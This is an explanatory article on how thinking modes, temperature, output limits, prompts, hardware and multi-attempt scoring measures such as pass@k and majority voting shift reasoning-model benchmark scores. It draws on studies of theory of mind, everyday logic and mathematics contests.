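Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three benchmarks. HiToM uses stories in which people move objects and sometimes deceive each other. The easiest questions ask where an object really is. Harder ones ask where one person thinks another person thinks it is, with up to four layers of belief. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states.

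The Qwen3 columns below compare the same weights with thinking off and on, while the last column compares two related models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% | 69.4% → 54.9% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 78.2% → 74.9% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% | 76.3% → 80.1% |

Thinking helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. More effort could also lower scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort level and 69.3% at its highest, while on ToMATO the effort level made almost no difference.

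A small change in the total score can hide many changes in individual answers. On the HiToM questions with four layers of belief, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking on, and 39 only with it off. The totals differ by just 10 questions, but the two modes gave different results on 88.

Gong and colleagues explain the losses as a failure of long reasoning. A model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics but has little to check against in a story about beliefs, so a long chain of thought may replace a correct initial interpretation with a wrong one. R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly long, with lengths peaking at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

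Another possible explanation is the output limit, which the researchers set to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust it. At four to five characters per token, this is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where R1's errors peak. Many of those responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Higher effort would make this more likely, so truncation could also account for some of o3's decline.

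In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after at most 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, well above its score in either normal mode. This result fits both explanations, because stopping early may have kept the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, or it may have left enough tokens to write an answer. Repeating the tests with a limit of 32,768 tokens, as DeepSeek used for R1, would help distinguish between them.

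Whether thinking helped Qwen3-8B on HiToM also depended on the answer options. The test is multiple-choice, and one example lists 15 possible locations for a pumpkin. With the options shown, Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% with thinking on and 55.7% with it off. Without the options, it scored 62.9% with thinking on and 51.0% with it off. R1's score also rose without the options, from 54.9% to 69.1%. When options were shown, the thinking models often searched for reasons to support one or another instead of following the story. Without options, they worked through the events in order.

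### Everyday logic

A low score can also mean that a model interpreted the question differently from the people who marked the answers. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. For 120 of them, formal logic and everyday judgement give different answers.

In classical logic, any "if" statement with a false condition is true. Since 2 + 2 does not equal 5, it follows that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. People generally reject this argument in everyday reasoning. They also accept some arguments that formal logic doesn't support. For example, people naturally conclude from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, but this doesn't follow in the standard logic of permission.

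The researchers compared thinking and instruct versions of two models, Olmo 3.1 32B and a Qwen3 model. Each pair shares a base model but differs in later training. The researchers prompted the instruct versions to reason step by step, so both versions wrote out their reasoning. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of training more than it tests thinking itself.

The table gives the share of the 120 disputed arguments on which each model agreed with everyday judgement.

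| Model | No extra instruction | Told to use everyday intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, thinking | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| Olmo 3.1, instruct | 46.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 27.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3, instruct | 59.2% | 80.3% |

Without an extra instruction, the thinking versions usually followed formal logic. Adding two sentences that asked for an intuitive answer and for what people would naturally infer more than doubled their agreement with everyday judgement, and put Olmo's thinking version ahead of its instruct version. On the 80 arguments where logic and everyday judgement agree, both thinking versions were right every time.

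The low scores therefore reflect a habit more than an inability, and the same habit would help someone checking a proof. Ozeki and colleagues chose the everyday answers themselves, based on well-known examples from logic and linguistics. It is not yet known how closely those answers match the judgements of a large group of people.

### Which tasks gain most?

Thinking raises mathematics scores the most. It added 57 points to Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on AIME 2025 and, in the test described earlier, about 36 points to the original Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2024. Scores on the accountancy exam, which also involves calculation, rose more than scores on most of the other Korean exams.

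Two features of mathematics probably contribute. A model can break a problem into steps and check each one, for example by putting a solution back into the equation. Mathematics also supplies many of the checkable problems that developers use to train reasoning models. Social situations and teaching decisions offer fewer such checks, during training and when the model answers.

It is hard to say how much each feature matters, but writing out steps is not harmful in itself on social questions. Gong and colleagues prompted two models to reason step by step on HiToM, which asks about beliefs, without using their thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. These results suggest that any harm from thinking mode comes from how reasoning models have learned to think, or from the short output limit, which would affect brief reasoning much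 less.

Thinking tends to raise scores less on questions that depend mainly on knowledge, and a model that already does well has little room to improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 94.5% of the pharmacist questions correctly with thinking off, so thinking could have added at most 5.5 percentage points.

These differences affect any average over several benchmarks. Switching thinking off will lower a hybrid model's average far more if half the questions are contest mathematics than if most of them test knowledge. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects how much a "thinking off" rule changes the ranking.

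### What else changes when thinking is switched on

An on/off difference measures the effect of thinking alone only if everything else stays the same. In practice, testers often change other settings at the same time. Write S(on, a) for a model's score with thinking on and settings a, and S(off, b) for its score with thinking off and settings b. The published difference then has two parts:

S(on, a) − S(off, b) = [S(on, b) − S(off, b)] + [S(on, a) − S(on, b)]

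The first bracket is the effect of thinking under settings b, and the second is the effect of changing the settings while thinking stays on. A reader can't separate these effects with only the two published scores, but could with a third run that has thinking on and uses settings b.

Hong and colleagues published enough results to separate the effect of thinking from that of one other setting, the language of the prompt. Some reasoning models did worse with Korean instructions, so the researchers tested those models with both Korean and English instructions and kept the language with the better average. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 62.1% with thinking off and Korean instructions, and 68.2% with thinking on and English instructions, a gain of 6.1 points. With Korean instructions in both modes, the thinking score was 67.0% and the gain was 4.9 points, so about a fifth of the original difference came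 from the change of language.

Even the smaller figure may not be due to thinking alone, because the researchers used greedy decoding with thinking off but a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with thinking on. Ozeki and colleagues also changed the sampling, using temperature 0 for the instruct models and default settings for the thinking models.

The same problem affects the Qwen3 re-ranking. Alibaba used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with thinking on, and 0.7 and 0.8 with thinking off. With thinking off, it also penalized tokens that had already appeared in the response. This reduces repetition, but it could interfere with a calculation that needs the same numbers several times. These settings could account for part of the 57-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The output limit was the same in both modes, so a difference in the limit can't be the cause.

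Default settings don't remove the problem, because each developer chooses its own. In *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that can interpret images, using default configurations unless they stated otherwise. The benchmark combines simple visual games with problems based on real scenes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8% overall, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.7%. The results table labels Claude as thinking but gives no mode for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are useful to someone who plans to use the defaults, but they don't show which model would be better with the same amount of thinking.

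Identical settings make it easier to attribute a score difference to thinking, but the result still depends on which settings the tester chose. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of thinking under a tight output limit, and a higher limit could change or even reverse that effect.

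## How do temperature, output limits and prompts change the result?

Giving every model the same settings can handicap one kind of model, as a tight output limit does to reasoning models. The alternative is to run each model with the settings its developer recommends, but then the differences in settings may explain part of any gap in the scores.

Two testers can follow a developer's official advice and still run a model differently, because some recommended settings are ranges. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, collected the recommended settings for 20 open reasoning models. For QwQ-32B, Alibaba recommended a range of 20 to 40 for top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a range of 0 to 2 for a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Zhu and colleagues chose 30 for top-k and 1 for the penalty.

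### How much of a score is chance?

Before crediting a difference to a setting, a tester needs to know how much scores vary when no setting changes. The standard error gives the typical distance between a measured score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For one attempt at each of N questions, with accuracy p, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
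|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points |

A model that gets 15 of 30 AIME problems right therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 68%.

Part of this error comes from which questions are on the test, and part from which answers the model samples. To measure the effect of sampling, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, 20 times each. Each run used a different seed, the number that starts the random sampling. The tests were the AIME 2024 contest, the AMC 2023 contest (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

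The reported standard deviations between runs range from 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the distance between high and low runs, because independent sampling on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. In a later retest of the same nine models on AIME 2024, the standard deviations were between 3.2 and 7.7 points. Even with these smaller deviations, two runs of one model can easily differ by several points.

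Repeating the test reduces only the sampling part of the error. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. At that accuracy, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so the choice of questions accounts for about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the sampling part from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but the total is still 6.9. Some of the remaining error cancels out when two models answer the same questions, because a hard set of questions tends to lower both scores.

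Zhu and colleagues ran the same small model 64 times on AIME 2024. It averaged 31.2%, but single runs ranged from 20.0% (6 correct answers) to 43.3% (13 correct answers). A developer who ran the test a few times and published the best result could have claimed a large improvement without further training.

The researchers also worked out how many runs a tester needs:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

Here N is the number of runs, not questions, s is the standard deviation between runs, ε is the error the tester will accept, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. With a standard deviation of 5.9 points and an acceptable error of 1 point, the tester needs about 94 runs. For four R1-Distill models, Zhu and colleagues needed 73 to 116 runs on AIME 2024 but only 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond, which has more questions. The 64 runs that DeepSeek used for both benchmarks were therefore too few for that precision on AIME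 and more than enough on GPQA Diamond.

Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but no more accurate. When Zhu and colleagues used the same seed for all 16 runs of a test, the smaller models' averages stopped changing after one or two runs in most cases. An average of 16 runs with one fixed seed can therefore amount to little more than a single run. Changing the seed moved the score far more than repeating the normal test did.

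### Why can temperature 0 harm a reasoning model?

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. This produced the shift of up to 15 points mentioned earlier. Higher temperatures tended to increase both peak accuracy and variation between runs. When they varied top-p instead, at a temperature of 0.8, accuracy changed by up to 8 points. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without making results less stable.

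Chance probably accounts for some of both figures. Each AIME score was an average of ten runs, so with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, its standard error was about 1.9. Even if the eleven settings were equally good, the best and worst averages would differ by about 6 points. The 15-point swing is well beyond that, but the 8-point swing is only slightly larger and was the largest found across nine models and three benchmarks, so the evidence that top-p affects scores is much weaker.

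Testers often use temperature 0 because it makes results nearly repeatable, but developers of reasoning models advise against it. In its report on R1, DeepSeek says that greedy decoding (temperature 0) led to more repetition in long outputs and to scores that varied considerably between versions of the model saved during training. Alibaba tells users in its Qwen3 usage notes not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition.

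Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can trap a model in a loop because it always picks the most likely next token. If a model has written the same sentence twice and the most likely continuation is to write it again, it can repeat the sentence until it reaches the output limit. At a higher temperature, the model has a small chance of leaving the loop at each token. If every token of the loop had a probability of 98%, the chance of staying in the loop for 200 tokens would be only about 2%. In practice, repetition tends to make a loop more likely to continue, so leaving it is harder than in this example. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens also has far more opportunities to enter a loop than a standard model that writes 500.

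Testing any model at temperature 0 has another drawback, because repeated runs give almost the same responses. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time at its normal temperature, that question contributes either 0 or 1 to the score at temperature 0, however often the tester repeats it. The lack of variation between runs can make the score look more certain than it is.

In a 2026 catalogue of 205 models, 33 didn't let users set the temperature. A tester who includes one of these can use the same temperature for every model only if the fixed value is known and all the others are run at it. The practical options are to accept the fixed setting and report it, or to leave the model out.

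### What happens when a model runs out of tokens?

Since an unfinished response usually counts as wrong, a score is the product of two numbers:

score = share of questions finished × accuracy among finished questions

A model can score low because it reasons badly or because it reaches its output limit before finishing. Suppose that, with no effective limit, a model would solve 57 of 60 easy questions and 20 of 40 hard ones, for a score of 77%. Under a tighter limit, it still finishes all the easy questions and solves 57, but it finishes only 10 of the hard ones and solves 7. Its accuracy on the 70 questions it finished is 91%, but its score on the whole test is 0.70 × 0.91, or 64%.

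The score is below the 77% the model could have reached because of the cut-off, and the accuracy among finished questions is above 77% because the model finished mostly easy questions. Results from Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that this pattern is common. Across six mathematics benchmarks, longer responses were more often wrong, particularly above 10,000 tokens, even when the model finished them. Harder problems plausibly lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. A tester therefore can't correct for truncation by dropping the unfinished questions.

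*LongProc* (Ye, Yin et al., 2025) provides the figures needed to apply the formula. It tested 23 models on tasks that require long, orderly outputs. In Countdown, the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. In Travel Planning, it plans a trip through several cities using only direct flights. Both prompts describe a search procedure and include an instruction to write out each step.

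Reasoning models could generate up to 16,000 tokens on every task. Standard models could generate up to 4,000 on the shorter Travel Planning problems and 10,000 on the longer Countdown problems. Ye and colleagues gave standard models lower limits because those models usually stop early even when allowed more tokens. In the table, each R1-Distill model follows a standard model of the same family and size.

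| Task and model | Output limit | Finished | Correct among finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, longer: Qwen 32B | 10,000 | 78% | 71% | 55% |
| Countdown, longer: R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 16,000 | 52% | 98% | 51% |
| Countdown, longer: Llama 70B | 10,000 | 68% | 90% | 61% |
| Countdown, longer: R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 16,000 | 51% | 92% | 47% |
| Travel, shorter: Qwen 32B | 4,000 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
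| Travel, shorter: R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 16,000 | 56% | 96% | 54% |
| Travel, shorter: Llama 70B | 4,000 | 94% | 92% | 86% |
| Travel, shorter: R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 16,000 | 77% | 92% | 71% |

The reasoning models scored lower in all four comparisons, although they were at least as accurate on the questions they finished. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to unfinished responses. The arithmetic clearly supports this, but it doesn't show that R1-Distill-Qwen would have solved 98% of the Countdown problems with a higher output limit, because the unfinished half may have been harder.

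If a higher limit left the finished answers unchanged, the new score would be at least the old score and at most the old score plus the share of responses left unfinished. On Countdown, that gives R1-Distill-Qwen a range of 51% to 99% and the standard Qwen model a range of 55% to 77%, so either could be better. On Travel Planning, the ranges are 54% to 98% for R1-Distill-Qwen and 95% to 96% for the standard model, so the reasoning model could win by at most 3 points, and only by solving nearly everything it left unfinished. With an open model, a tester can narrow the range by letting the unfinished responses continue from where they stopped.

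Truncation doesn't always reverse a result. On the longer Travel Planning problems, R1-Distill-Qwen finished only 36% of its responses, compared with 82% for the standard Qwen model, but it still scored higher (22% vs. 5%).

Temperature may have contributed to the truncation, since Ye and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model. If some responses were stuck in loops, raising the output limit would only have made the loops longer, while a temperature of 0.6 might have let the model finish. The published figures don't separate looping from long but useful reasoning.

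Whether these low scores are unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. If a reader can use only 16,000 tokens per problem, 54% is the right estimate of how R1-Distill-Qwen performs at these settings. Ye and colleagues describe the models as inefficient, since they had up to four times as many tokens and still finished less often. But 54% is only a lower bound on the share of problems the model can solve at all.

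### How much does the prompt matter?

A model that follows instructions has been trained on input in a particular format, called a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: a mathematics instruction inside the template, the template alone, and the bare question. Models did best with the instruction and template together, and worse without the template. Base models can be an exception, because they haven't had that training. Giving every model the same bare prompt would therefore still put some at a disadvantage.

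The position of an instruction matters less. When Zhu and colleagues moved the request to think step by step from after the question to before it, AIME scores changed by less than 2 points. Most models did slightly better with the request after the question.

Worked examples can change whether thinking helps. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple operations with letters, such as deciding whether a string reads the same backwards. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings with thinking on and off, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

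| Worked examples | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking raised the score by 3.6 points when the prompt had no examples and lowered it by 8.0 points when the prompt had one. With four examples, the model recognised 91% of the palindromes with thinking off and 77% with it on. Larni and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought interferes with decisions the model can already make directly.

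Truncation can't explain the loss with four examples, because every response contained an answer that the scoring program could read. Temperature might play a part. All the tests used temperature 0, which Alibaba advised against for the thinking mode of Qwen3, an earlier model in the same series. But temperature can't explain the reversal by itself, because it was the same with and without examples. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have drawn a conclusion about thinking that the other prompts contradict.

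### Multiple-choice questions

Some test programs score multiple-choice questions without having the model generate any text. The program supplies the question, the options and the word "Answer:", then counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token as its answer. This method takes little compute, and temperature and output limits don't affect it.

This method works well for base models but poorly for reasoning models. The program reads the probabilities before the model has written any thinking, so it measures something like a first guess. Starting with a letter also differs from how reasoning models were trained, which was to begin with reasoning. A low score from this method is therefore weak evidence of how the model performs in normal use. Standard models can't write out their working either, but they depend on it less.

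The order of the answer options also affects scores. GPQA Diamond doesn't fix the order, and Zhu and colleagues found that some test programs always put the correct answer first. When they moved the correct answer to different positions, most of the changes in the R1-Distill models' scores were larger than 5 points. The models did best when the correct answer came first.

| Model | Correct answer always first | DeepSeek's published score |
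|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.7% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.4% | 62.1% |

A preference for the first option could easily produce gaps of this size, though other differences between the two test set-ups may also contribute. Suppose a model is unsure about 40% of the questions and chooses A on half of those. It gets 20% of the test right by guessing if the correct answer is always A, but only 10% if the options are shuffled so that the correct answers are spread evenly.

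### Hardware, software and versions of a test

Two testers can use the same model, prompt and temperature and still get different results. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same tests on five computing clusters with different graphics processors. AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-weight model from the OpenRS project and 6 points for R1-Distill-7B, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that is likely to be chance, but hardware can have a real effect. Processors may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, as happens many times in long reasoning, this can change which one comes next, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

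Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they split a model across two processors instead of running it on one. Scores changed by less than 2 points, with no consistent direction.

The test software can also change scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two test harnesses while keeping the model, hardware, seeds and sampling settings the same. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. They describe the differences as generally 1 to 2 points, which understates the 4.5-point gap for S1.1-7B. With only three runs per harness, though, chance could explain much of that gap.

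"AIME 2024" has more than one version. Some of the problems include diagrams, which a text-only model can't see. One version describes every diagram in drawing code, another leaves out diagrams that aren't needed for the solution, and a third has none. Zhu and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME datasets, and that models usually did better with the full descriptions.

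These effects don't simply add up. Most of the evidence comes from small models on tests with few questions, and a large model's score on a benchmark with thousands of questions should vary less. But developers often advertise leads of 2 or 3 points on AIME or GPQA Diamond, and several of these choices could create or remove a lead of that size.

### Tables with different settings for each model

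Recent studies often put reasoning and standard models in one table but run them with different settings. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 1,460 puzzles that need only school-level knowledge. It used a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning models and 0.7 for standard ones, allowed every model its maximum output length, and chose the highest effort level for models with an effort setting.

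The generous limit suits the test because several of the leading reasoning models averaged 25,000 to 30,000 tokens per puzzle, and a common limit of 16,000 would have cut off many of their responses. The different temperatures make it harder to measure the effect of thinking. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 54.9% with thinking at temperature 1.0 and 37.6% without thinking at 0.7. Thinking probably accounts for most of the 17-point difference, but temperature may account for some of it.

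Larni and colleagues did the reverse, using temperature 0 for every model but allowing 8,192 output tokens with thinking on and 2,048 with it off. They also ran the models with different software and at different numerical precisions, because no single program ran all of them reliably. This matters little when they compare two modes of Qwen3.6-27B, which used the same software and precision, but it makes comparisons between models less certain.

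The "non-thinking" label is misleading in one row of their results. DeepSeek-R1-32B always reasons, and its "non-thinking" run only stopped recording the reasoning separately. With four worked examples, the model's accuracy at picking the longest string in a list fell from 99.8% in the thinking run to 43.3% in the "non-thinking" run. Its accuracy at counting the edits needed to turn one string into another fell from 37.5% to zero. If the lower output limit applied to this run, the model was still reasoning but could produce only a quarter as much output, and truncation may explain much of the loss. Readers who took the label literally would attribute the whole loss to turning reasoning off.

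A study can control the input carefully and still leave other differences. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) ranked 16 reasoning models and four standard ones on 2,967 questions about company reports. For each question, every model received the same five passages of up to 1,000 tokens. Spörer argues that differences in accuracy therefore come from the models.

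The shared passages rule out one explanation, but the grader and the service used to run a model also varied. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers of 16 models, while Claude Opus 4.8 marked those of the last four. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own service, but answered all of them through another company's. The ranking uses the answers from the other company's service, so a customer of Moonshot's might get slightly worse results.

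The study is also inconsistent about which models reason. Its summary classifies GLM 5 and Mistral 3, which came fourth and fifth, as non-reasoning models, but its model list has GLM 5 running in reasoning mode. That leaves Mistral 3 as the only evidence that a non-reasoning model can compete near the top. It scored 81.3%, ahead of 12 of the 16 reasoning models, although 13.0% of its answers contained unsupported claims.

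### Should testers use the same settings or the best ones?

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. The output limit should be high enough to avoid truncation, and each instruction-following model should use its own chat template. For small benchmarks such as AIME, they recommend at least ten runs and reporting the average and standard deviation. They also recommend using standard hardware and software, using a marking program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and publishing the code, prompts and outputs.

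When they retested published models under these rules, some reported gains disappeared. The developers of three OpenRS models had claimed improvements of 10 to 15 points over R1-Distill-1.5B on mathematics tests. In the retest on AIME 2024, the original model scored 28.7% and the OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences well within the noise. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same original, scored 37.0%. Its 8.3-point lead over the original is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

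Even this retest didn't use the same output limit for every model. Most models had 32,768 tokens, but those built on Qwen2.5-Math had 4,096 because of their design. The rule was to give each model enough room, as far as its design allowed.

Tuning each model can also inflate its score. If a tester tries eleven temperatures and reports the best result from the same questions, that score will be partly luck. With a standard error of 1.9 points for each average, the best of eleven equally good settings would look about 3 points better than it is. A developer who tunes its own model this way and runs a rival once at default settings gives its own model that 3-point advantage without improving it. Testers can avoid this by tuning every model equally on questions that aren't in the final test, such as an earlier year's AIME.

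Zhu and colleagues instead follow each developer's recommended settings. This takes fewer resources, is closer to what most users will do, and gives the tester less freedom to favour a model. They also ask testers to rerun comparison models under the same conditions rather than copy published scores. But developers may have chosen their recommended settings because they did well on these benchmarks.

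When comparing reasoning and standard models, it is usually better to start with each model's recommended settings and a generous output limit, because temperature 0 or a tight limit can penalise a reasoning model for a choice few users would make. A second run with shared settings is still useful. If the same model wins both runs by more than the noise, the choice of settings has little effect on the ranking. If the order changes, neither run alone is enough to establish which model is better.

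## What happens when a score combines several attempts?

A tester can also change a score by letting the model try each question several times. The same 64 responses can give very different scores, depending on how the tester combines them. Developers use four main measures and often print them side by side:

- Avg@k is the average accuracy of k separate attempts.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.
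- Cons@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k attempts. "Cons" is short for consensus, and researchers also call the method majority voting.
- Best-of-n is the accuracy of the one response that a verifier chooses from n attempts. The verifier can be a program that runs tests, a second model that scores responses, or a measure of the model's own confidence.

Someone who doesn't know the answer can match all of these scores except pass@k. A user who asks once gets a correct answer about as often as Avg@k indicates, and a user who asks several times can take the most common answer or run a verifier. But pass@k counts a question as solved even if four of five responses are wrong and nothing shows which one is right.

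Pass@k is achievable when a perfect verifier exists. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) used Lean, software that automatically checks formal mathematical proofs. Programming is less clear-cut, because a user's own tests may miss errors that a benchmark's hidden tests catch.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and makes five independent attempts. The expected Avg@5 is 60%, the same as for one attempt. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the correct answer needs at least three of the five votes:

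cons@5 = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%

Pass@5 counts a failure only when all five attempts are wrong:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

The best-of-5 score depends on the verifier. The table is based on a verifier that picks a correct response 80% of the time when it has both correct and wrong ones to choose from. It also shows the results when each attempt has only a 40% chance of being correct.

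| Measure | 60% chance, wrong attempts agree | 40% chance, wrong attempts agree | 40% chance, wrong attempts all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avg@5 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Cons@5 | 68% | 32% | 71% |
| Best-of-5 | 81% | 74% | 74% |
| Pass@5 | 99% | 92% | 92% |

Voting lowers the score from 40% to 32% if the wrong attempts agree, because the wrong answer usually wins. If the wrong attempts all differ, two correct attempts are enough to win, and voting raises the score to 71% (with ties broken at random). More attempts strengthen the effect. With 64 attempts and wrong answers that agree, a 60% chance of a correct answer becomes about 95%, and a 40% chance becomes about 5%.

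The attempts also have to be independent. At temperature 0, all five responses would be nearly identical, and the four measures would give almost the same score.

### Voting on real benchmarks

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published both single-attempt scores and the results of voting among 64 attempts.

| Test | o1-preview, one attempt | o1-preview, vote of 64 | o1, one attempt | o1, vote of 64 |
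|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 78.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 65.9% | 73.7% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Voting added 9 points to o1's AIME score but less than 1 point to its GPQA Diamond score. One likely reason is that AIME answers are numbers, so wrong answers can vary widely, while GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are limited to a few options and match more often. Voting also erased o1's four-point lead over o1-preview on GPQA Diamond.

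Voting made o1 slightly worse on the biology questions. The change is too small to mean much, because the voting scores correspond to 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19, and o1's score fell by less than one question.

### How to estimate pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each question and see whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. A better way is to make more attempts than k and calculate what a random group of k would have achieved. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the estimator that researchers now generally use:

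pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the model made at the question, c is the number that were correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. Testers apply the formula to each question and average the results.

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only wrong attempts. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary average.

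Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ from the measured accuracy of 20% is a shortcut that gives only 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this shortcut produces scores that are too low on average. The error shrinks as n grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts pass@10 at about 94% for 50 correct attempts out of 200. The full formula gives 94.8% and the shortcut gives 94.4%, so the choice hardly matters at this size.

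The number of attempts, k, can decide which model looks better. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with a made-up test of three problems. One set of solutions has success chances of 0.1%, 70% and 90% per attempt, and the other has 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt, the first set leads by 53% to 13%. With 20 attempts, the second leads by 84% to 67%, because it has a realistic chance of solving each problem.

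Both results could be useful. Someone who can check solutions automatically might prefer the second model, while someone who will read one answer and act on it should choose the first.

### Repeated attempts with and without thinking

Ma and colleagues tested how repeated attempts affect the comparison between thinking and non-thinking modes. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with no setting to turn thinking off. They made it skip its thinking and go straight to its solution by filling the thinking section with a statement that the thinking was finished.

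Without a token limit, thinking gave higher single-attempt scores on five of the seven benchmarks. The non-thinking mode caught up as the number of attempts (k) grew, and it matched the thinking mode on all seven at the largest k. A tester who reported only pass@64 on AIME could conclude that thinking made no difference, although it made a single answer more likely to be correct.

The researchers also limited both modes to 3,500 tokens per attempt and compared several ways of choosing an answer. These are the AIME 2024 results:

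| Method | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident response | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Majority vote | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Pass@k | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The non-thinking score ranges from 20% to 77% with the same weights and token limit. Thinking is 20 points ahead when the tester takes the most confident response, but slightly behind under the other three methods. Those deficits are about one problem out of 30, so they don't show that the non-thinking mode is better. The gap between pass@k and the other methods is more informative because it shows that, in both modes, the model found many correct answers that none of the three selection methods picked out.

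### Verifiers and the "pass@1" label

A good verifier recovers some of those answers. For o1's AIME 2024 result, OpenAI generated 1,000 responses per problem and used a trained scoring model to choose among them. o1 scored 93% this way, 10 points more than it did by voting among 64 responses.

OpenAI also measured the value of selection in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It entered a version of o1 that had further training in programming and could submit 50 solutions per problem. Choosing the submissions with tests and a scoring model earned 213 points, while choosing them at random would have earned 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal. That result is close to a pass@k score, because the contest's marking identified the good solutions.

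The table below compares the two SWE-bench Verified scores from the *Kimi K2* report, mentioned earlier, with those of two Claude models.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 65.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |

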